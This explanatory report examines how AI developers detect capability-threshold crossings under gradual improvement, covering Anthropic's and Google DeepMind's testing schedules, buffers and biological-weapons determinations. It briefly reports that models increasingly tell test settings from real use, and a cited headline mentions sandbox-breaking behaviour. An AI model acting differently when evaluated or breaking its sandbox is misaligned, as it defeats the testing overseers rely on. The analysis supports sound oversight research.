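# Detecting when AI systems cross a capability threshold through gradual improvement

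## What a capability threshold is and how one can be crossed without a jump

A capability threshold is a level of ability, or a speed of progress, at which an AI developer has said it will strengthen its safeguards. The developer describes in advance something a model might one day do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises specific protections if a model becomes able to do it. These might be filters on what users can ask, or tighter security around the files that make up the model. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. It lets a company keep building while a danger is remote, without taking precautions that today's models don't need. But someone has to notice when the condition is met, which is hard when models improve through many small releases.

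Anthropic published the first framework of such commitments in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have followed, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whatever its release plans. The required response is not always so firm. Anthropic's policy used to say that the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. In February 2026 it replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases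 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Governments have begun to require such frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the EU AI Act all built on the companies' own documents, as GovAI notes. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules. The EU also uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) presents this rule alongside the companies' thresholds. A developer can count operations before training ends, but it has to test the model to learn what it can do.

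### Levels and rates

A level threshold describes what one model can do. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one such threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI applied a level threshold in 2026 when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

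A rate threshold describes how fast capability improves from model to model. Anthropic has one for AI research. The company considers it crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities in aggregate to improve at double the earlier rate, and if automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

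A footnote in the policy explains what "double" means. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with 3 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each unit of it go 3 times as far. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, then grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of progress into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress. The February 2026 wording could be read as requiring only doubled productivity, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April after readers pointed it out. When progress is gradual, a wording choice like this could change the date of a crossing by months.

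The same row of Anthropic's table also contains a level condition, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. So one threshold can include both a level test and a rate test. Testers can in principle establish a level by examining a single model, but measuring a rate requires a dated series of models. A change in the rate can be detected only after several models have followed the steeper trend.

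### Crossing and detection

A crossing occurs when a model, or the pace of progress, reaches a threshold, and detection occurs when somebody establishes that this has happened. Until then, the developer handles the model with safeguards it chose for a weaker one, which can be very different from those it plans for the threshold. For its AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical activity in its own AI development, and to complete ambitious security projects for defending against the world's best-resourced attackers.

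A test can miss a crossing when testers do too little elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A capable model then gets a low score. A test can also be saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them, and a real improvement then doesn't show in the results. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model can also cross a threshold after launch without its developer releasing anything new. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, users keep finding better prompts and tools, so an ability that was inaccessible at launch may become accessible months later.

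Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard the two dates are to pin down. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August 2026 risk report placed its models below the threshold, and METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, then spent 11 weeks checking the claim against internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that five days later Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Detection took nearly four months or longer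 if METR's suspicion is correct, but came before the crossing if Anthropic is right that its current models have not crossed the threshold.

People outside the company had less evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step up and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. The acceleration is visible only when the chart includes the unreleased models.

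### How steady progress produces a qualitative change

Steady improvement in a skill can abruptly change what the skill is good for. A laboratory protocol or an intrusion into a computer network, for example, might take 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20. The last column gives the same calculation for a task of 100 steps.

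| Success per step | Errors per 100 steps | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 82% | 37% |

Suppose the rows are four successive releases. On a test of single steps, the gains are 5 points, then 3, then 1, so progress seems to be tapering off. On the 20-step task, the gains are 24, 31 and 15 points. The model has gone from succeeding about one time in eight to four times in five, which for most purposes turns it from a curiosity into a useful tool. If the threshold is "completes the task more often than not", the model crosses it between the second and third releases, at a per-step reliability of about 0.966, where a chart of per-step scores has no bend.

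The example is simplified. In real work, errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands the task will fail at many of its steps, and clustering makes the curve less steep. Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. If the 0.90 model has a checking tool that catches every failed step and allows one fresh, independent attempt, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. Its success rate on the whole task then rises from 12 to 82 per cent, although the underlying model is the same and a developer might well list the tool as a minor feature.

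*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium to a lump can raise the average number of neutrons that each neutron releases from just below one to just above one, so that a reaction that would have died out runs away instead. After a thousand generations, almost none of the original neutrons would be left at an average of 0.99, while each would have become about 21,000 at an average of 1.01. The supplement also uses the example of the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise has much the same gross anatomy.

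These analogies show that threshold effects exist, but they are weak evidence that AI is about to reach any particular one. If Anyone Builds It concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds are, so nobody can tell how close a current model is to one. Even companies that set their own thresholds don't fully know in advance how they will tell whether a model has passed one. Anthropic, for example, writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle the question.

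### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden abilities under the name "emergence". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. Typical charts showed models performing at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. Multi-step reasoning was one reported example.

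Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the choice of metric. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right. A 20-symbol answer must have all 20 symbols correct, so the score rises sharply while accuracy per symbol improves slowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding that performance follows a smooth and predictable curve when scored by a continuous measure, such as the probability that a model assigns to each correct piece of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a perfectly continuous improvement will look like a sudden jump if every score above a chosen cut-off is reported as 1 and every score below it as 0.

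Later evidence on whether the jumps are a mirage is mixed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps persisted under continuous metrics. It also describes the view that a model stays at chance on a hard task until its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a critical value. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Others doubt that larger models gain separate new abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that these models only get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions.

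*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports that even a change on a continuous scale can be a jump in practice if it carries performance from below a relevant baseline to above it. Schaeffer's result helps with forecasting, because a measure that rises smoothly can give warning before a related measure jumps. But companies set their biological weapons thresholds on whether somebody with a science degree could end up with a working weapon, which is much closer to pass or fail than the probability of the next correct symbol. Changing the metric doesn't remove the jump in what people can do with the system.

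### Why small releases escape notice

Small releases mostly escape the scrutiny that large ones attract, partly by design. The Frontier Model Forum explains that when a model is far from a threshold, a modest gain over an earlier model may be acceptable without in-depth assessment. For incremental improvements, testers may also be able to estimate from previous assessments how much capability better elicitation would add, while a big jump calls for more extensive experiments. This is a reasonable way to limit expensive testing, especially trials with human participants, but it means that a series of small releases can add up to the same gain as one big launch with far less testing. The Forum recognizes that small benchmark gains near a threshold could correspond to meaningful progress, and it notes that many developers set in advance an amount of improvement, or an interval of time, that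 triggers fuller tests. The advice about small gains helps only developers who already have a fair idea of how near the threshold is.

Comparing each model with the one before it makes the problem worse. In what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer can clear a new model by showing that it performs about as well as a model that certain safeguards already make safe, provided the new model gets the same safeguards. Model B may perform about as well as A, and C about as well as B, while C performs much better than A. These small differences can add up unnoticed unless someone keeps comparing new models with a fixed reference. A tester who regarded 5 points on the single-step test as negligible would have cleared every release in the table above, from 12 to 82 per cent.

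Version names don't help in deciding which releases deserve a closer look. The version number rose by one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the models grew by very different amounts. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. An unofficial estimate that If Anyone Builds It cites puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion, roughly ten times GPT-3. Size is also a poor guide to ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, where there is no parameter count to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 was numbered a tenth of a version above its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged that the new model did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was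 becoming increasingly difficult.

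## Testing on a schedule: Anthropic's compute and calendar triggers and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A full assessment for dangerous capabilities can take about a month, so a developer that ships many small updates can't easily run one on each. It can instead test on a schedule, whenever its models have improved by a set amount or a set time has passed. To keep a model from crossing the real threshold unnoticed between tests, the developer acts when a score reaches a lower threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began with numerical schedules, and both have since dropped the part that depended on compute.

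### Every fourfold increase and every three months

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months. The three-month rule covered improvements that come after the training run, as staff find better ways to fine-tune a model (train it further for particular kinds of work) and connect it to tools.

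Anthropic worried that a training run could overshoot a threshold it was supposed to stop short of, because developers train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests are slow. The company therefore set its tests to trigger below the dangerous level, and aimed for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute. If a model scores just under the trigger, it can have at most four times as much effective compute by the next test. The real threshold lies at six times, so training can continue by another factor of 1.5 while the testers work. If a model reached the trigger and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model turned out to be past the real threshold already, the company would lock down access to the model's files and revise its policy, for example by testing more often.

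A model can still improve a lot within a fourfold step. If the algorithms stay the same during a training run, the last fourfold step uses three-quarters of the computation, so the last test before the end could come when the model has had only a quarter of its training. Anthropic expected that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling.

The sixfold buffer was also hard to establish, because testers would have to predict what a model with six times the compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to show the buffer existed. It lacked techniques for making such predictions with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal for the time being, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become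 necessary.

### What effective compute captures and misses

Developers can record raw computation, but they have to infer the contribution of better algorithms from performance. They look at how performance rises with computation under an older training recipe, then estimate how much computation that recipe would have needed to match the new model. If it would have needed four times what the baseline model used, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the new model was trained with only twice as much computation as the baseline.

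The result depends on how they measure performance. Anthropic's example in 2023 was the model's loss on a test set of text. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the whole method an open research question. Google DeepMind, which used the same concept in 2024, estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model only about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

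Anthropic's 2025 definition of effective compute applies to a pretrained model, meaning one that has been through only the main stage of training. It therefore excludes gains from later training, better prompts, and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. It also excludes gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, because the extra computation happens at run time. The checking tool in the previous section's 20-step example would not have changed effective compute.

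The calendar rule was supposed to cover this gap. Anthropic said it counted these improvements in months because it had no metric for their impact. But if researchers get faster at post-training, models improve more in the same number of months, and the rule doesn't shorten the interval between tests.

### From three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold compute rule but extended the testing interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Anthropic had also just finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it said the teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation.

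That elicitation still had gaps. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason in writing, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In its published account, Anthropic described the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. An employee who had worked on the policy was more exact in an online discussion, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. This is a fair defence for models far from the thresholds, but it gets weaker as each release brings them closer.

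In the same update, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for anyone to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Testers would instead informally forecast how much the results could improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing.

The new procedure had two stages. In the first, staff would "routinely" make a preliminary check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither was true, no further testing was necessary, though the officer responsible for the policy could still order it. Because each model was compared with the last one comprehensively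 assessed, gains from a series of small releases could add up and trigger a new assessment.

Critics objected to "routinely", which sets no deadline. If nobody makes the preliminary check at six months, the full assessment doesn't start then either. One critic wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, and the Anthropic employee replied that the policy already included one. Another participant pointed out that the new rule seemed to set a date for starting the testing, while the old one had implied a date for finishing it. The participant thought the change was reasonable, because nobody knows in advance how long a thorough assessment will take, but said it meant that six months was no longer a firm maximum between completed assessments. Anthropic allowed about a month for testing and a decision, so the gap could reach seven months even if the check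 happened on time. The original critic accepted that the company surely intended six months at most, but complained that outsiders couldn't cite the wording as a clear commitment.

The 2023 rule was also ambiguous, and a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the three-month condition applied during training or only after it. A comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made a more serious complaint about the 2024 text, which was that Anthropic no longer defined the evaluations in advance. It said staff would design them as they went and send the evidence to a chief executive with strong incentives to release the model. Anthropic had argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Both points have some merit, but changing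 the tests every time makes it harder to tell how much a model has improved since the last assessment, and the estimate of the safety buffer depends on knowing that.

### Risk reports in place of triggers

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering capabilities, the ways a model might cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. Anthropic said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The largest change was that the company no longer promised to meet its strictest safeguard standards if other developers do not. It argued that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones may take the lead.

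Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the three-to-six-month interval between Risk Reports and adds a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than the documents it issues with each model, and didn't want to rewrite them at short notice to include recent events. If it publishes reports six months apart, each with a coverage date 30 days before publication, a model released the day after one coverage date would first appear in a Risk Report about seven months later.

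Off-cycle analyses are supposed to fill such gaps. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules are based on capability and can in principle include gains from post-training and tools, which effective compute missed. But the threshold is now "significantly" rather than a number, and the policy sets no deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days.

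In the first months under this system, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's August report had missed a crossing of the early warning threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. It was also considering another update to the policy.

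GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi counts the periodic reports among the few commitments in the policy that seem to matter, and sees the rest as a plan that the company can change at any time.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Below each one it sets an alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In May 2024 the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) did not include either interval. The company instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show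 an exceptional jump in capability.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, staff examine versions of the model after post-training runs. They look at its size and general benchmark scores, and may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. As in Anthropic's 2024 rule, they compare it with the last version that had a full assessment. These checks could miss an update that improves one dangerous skill and little else, because general benchmarks may not reveal the improvement.

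A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card, for example, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. After an alert, experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The response is usually stronger safeguards, but Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Moving the threshold makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy. But if the experts overestimate the distance, moving it uses up the safety buffer when it is needed.

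Some of the thresholds are defined too vaguely for anyone to measure a buffer in front of them. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks differs from a lower tier only in referring to "severe" instead of "significant" harm, and that the framework doesn't explain the difference.

Google DeepMind also writes that it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. The word "may" leaves the decision with the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found this kind of discretionary wording in most of them. They grant that discretion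 may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent, though the scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

### How large the buffer has to be

The minimum buffer is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between tests. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, the real threshold is 150, and the developer tests every six months. Models gain 7.5 points between tests, so the alert threshold has to be 142.5 or lower. If the developer's best model scores just under 142.5 in January, its best model in July, when the next test is due, will score just under 150.

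Now suppose that progress speeds up right after the January test and nobody notices.

| Actual progress per year | Model crosses the threshold after | Time undetected | Points above the threshold at the July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 6 months | none | 0 |
| 22.5 points | 4 months | 2 months | 3.75 |
| 30 points | 3 months | 3 months | 7.5 |
| 45 points | 2 months | 4 months | 15 |

If the rate of progress doubles, the model passes the threshold in April and no one detects this for three months. To restore the original protection, the developer has to double the buffer to 15 points or test every three months.

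In practice, even a 7.5-point buffer is too small. If testing and the decision take a month, during which the model keeps improving at the same rate, the buffer needs another 1.25 points. If a test can understate a model's ability by 2 points, because of weak elicitation or chance, the buffer needs another 2 points. That brings it to 10.75 points and lowers the alert threshold to 139.25. But a bigger buffer also produces more alerts for models that are still safely below the threshold.

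Google DeepMind's provision for faster testing addresses the right problem, but it depends on someone noticing that progress has sped up. If the full assessments are the only measurements, nobody sees the speedup until the July test, when the model has already crossed the threshold, so the provision only helps with the next interval. Smaller checks between assessments, like the ones Google DeepMind makes after post-training runs, could give an earlier warning if they track the dangerous skill closely enough.

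A trigger based on effective compute brings tests forward when progress accelerates, even if no one notices the acceleration. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy in the previous section, models take about 7.6 months to gain a factor of four. If the rate of progress doubles, to 81-fold a year, they take about 3.8 months, so the test comes due twice as soon. The sixfold buffer stays the same size relative to the step between tests. This works only for progress that effective compute measures, so if an acceleration came from post-training, tools or longer reasoning, the next test would still have come only when the calendar required it.

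## Biological weapons thresholds: acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

A developer can test a model at the right time and still not know whether it has crossed a threshold. This happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 with their thresholds for biological weapons. Neither could show whether its new model had crossed the threshold, but both applied the stronger safeguards anyway. They followed a rule-out standard, under which a developer must apply those safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

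### Two launches in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that no earlier Claude model had carried. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required the safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and for any model that it had not shown to be far enough below one. According to the same document, Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but started preparing them because it expected that models in the near future might.

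Anthropic's *System card* (2025), released with Opus 4, covers trials of uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. It also covers expert attempts to draw out dangerous help, long automated tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic later explained that, because scores were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people who have basic science training to develop a biological weapon. But such tests cover only parts of the work, mostly on paper or on a screen, and nobody can test directly whether someone would end up with a working weapon.

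In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined the strengths of an existing research tool and an existing tool that operates a web browser, and added a terminal for running code. A testing schedule based on training compute could easily have missed a step like this. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that some safety tests indicated more risk than with earlier models. Fortune (2025) reported that the extra safeguards included refusing suspect prompts and flagging risky requests for expert review.

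In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. One criticism of Anthropic's decision was that the company had also "ruled out" needing the next level, ASL-4, which its policy did not publicly define. Outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below a threshold they haven't seen. Anthropic had broken a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

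### The argument for making developers show absence

A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might have completed it with more elicitation. A missed crossing could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, while a false alarm mostly inconveniences legitimate users. If both premises hold, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer who wants to use the weaker safeguards.

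Ruling out a crossing can be hard, even with a fairly good test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Its test would miss the ability one time in ten, and a model without the ability always fails. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability anyway is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2.4 per cent. If a missed crossing would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever the chance is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The developer should therefore apply them even though the model failed the test. No test brings the chance down to zero, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before a company can say it has ruled out a crossing.

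Tests measure something different from what the threshold covers, so their scores can overstate the real danger as well as understate it. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221. It also scored above 0.80, the mark Anthropic considers notable, on both of the long planning tasks it was given. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, these results support the view that it "may cross" the threshold for known biological weapons. They don't establish that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic also plans to retire another of its automated tests, partly because it can pass designs that would not work.

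### What early safeguards cost

How well the second premise holds depends on the safeguards. Those Anthropic introduced in 2025 narrowly targeted extended help with weapons work and were not meant to stop users from looking up commonly available facts. The company expected them to produce some false positives and moderately increase computing costs.

The safeguards of 2026 are much broader. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations, which differ only in their safeguards. Fable's automated filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to a less capable model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on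 Fable 5 by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false positives. Anthropic had thus decided it could do without most of the original blocks. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's defence, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, is that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This is a real difficulty, and a filter has to block some honest work to catch them. But false alarms become more harmful as the safeguards get broader. If a missed crossing does only 5 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer in the example should act at a probability of about 17 per cent instead of 2, and the failed test would be enough to clear the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act too early and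 leaving people exposed if they wait.

The benefit of acting early also depends on whether the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In one way this supports early activation, because it is better to find such a gap while the models are only possibly dangerous. Anthropic had said it wanted to develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

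### From precaution to permanent assumption

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. That threshold, now called CB-1, is for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it had "conservatively treated" its earlier models as over the threshold. It says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether any model passes it. OpenAI also remained unsure, and used almost the same sentence about the lack of definitive evidence when it released GPT-5.

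If a company can't rule out an ability in one model, it will rarely be able to rule it out in a better one, unless the tests improve faster than the models do. It also has less reason to try. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the corresponding safeguards are already in place. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

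For CB-1 I would not call this a failure of the standard.

As models improve, the assumption that they have crossed the threshold becomes more likely to be true, and the safeguards are already in place when they cross it. But nobody learns when the crossing happened, or how early or late the tests would have detected it, and both would help in judging the tests for the next threshold.

### CB-2 and the experts a model would have to replace

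The next threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic considers such expertise the main barrier to novel weapons at present. It adopted this definition of the threshold in version 3.3 of its policy. Under the earlier, more general definition, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and objects that it treats scarce expertise as the only bottleneck that matters.

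In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the threshold's old wording, that finding would have come close to counting as a crossing.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 three months later were no easier to interpret. On an automated design task, the model matched the best performers among 57 people from the relevant part of the US labour market. In a planning exercise where every team had the model's help, graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

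Anthropic ruled out CB-2 because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, built on weak plans instead of challenging them, and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

These are good reasons, but they rest on observed failures, and the lower-bound premise is a reason to be cautious about that kind of evidence. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. It saw similar weaknesses in the released model, so it kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

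Outside reviewers agreed, in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they criticized how little evidence supported this conclusion. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons. On the automated design task, they estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model, whose allowance of a million tokens (pieces of text) would cost about $50. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent group to check its biological conclusions, as it had for automated research.

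Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 expanded biological safeguards even though it judged both to be below the CB-2 threshold. If either judgment is wrong, the mistake will do less damage because those safeguards are already in place.

### Conclusions inherited from an earlier model

Anthropic released several models between June and November 2026, and it based its CB-2 verdicts partly on comparisons with models it had already assessed.

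| Model | Date | Comparison that supported "not CB-2" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 |

Applying an older model's conclusion to a new model is safest when the new model is weaker. Anthropic could conclude that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its automated research threshold because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. When the new model is better, the conclusion carries over only if the gain is smaller than the old model's distance from the threshold. Nobody has measured that distance for CB-2. The judgment on Mythos 5 was already unclear, so even a modest gain might be enough to cross the threshold, and small gains can add up unnoticed unless testers compare every release with a fixed reference.

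How large a step looks also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 compares its biological results with those of Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company called the same model "a major step up from Opus 5". Both descriptions can be true, but the comparison with Mythos 5.1 makes the change since July easy to overlook.

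Besides judging the two models similar, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Testers observed this directly in the new model, so it would hold even if the comparison were misleading. The experts' rating scale also helps, because a 4 means the same thing whichever model came before. But neither protects against an error repeated in every round of testing. If testers never find the prompts that bring out a model's best ideas, each new model will seem to have the same weakness as the last.

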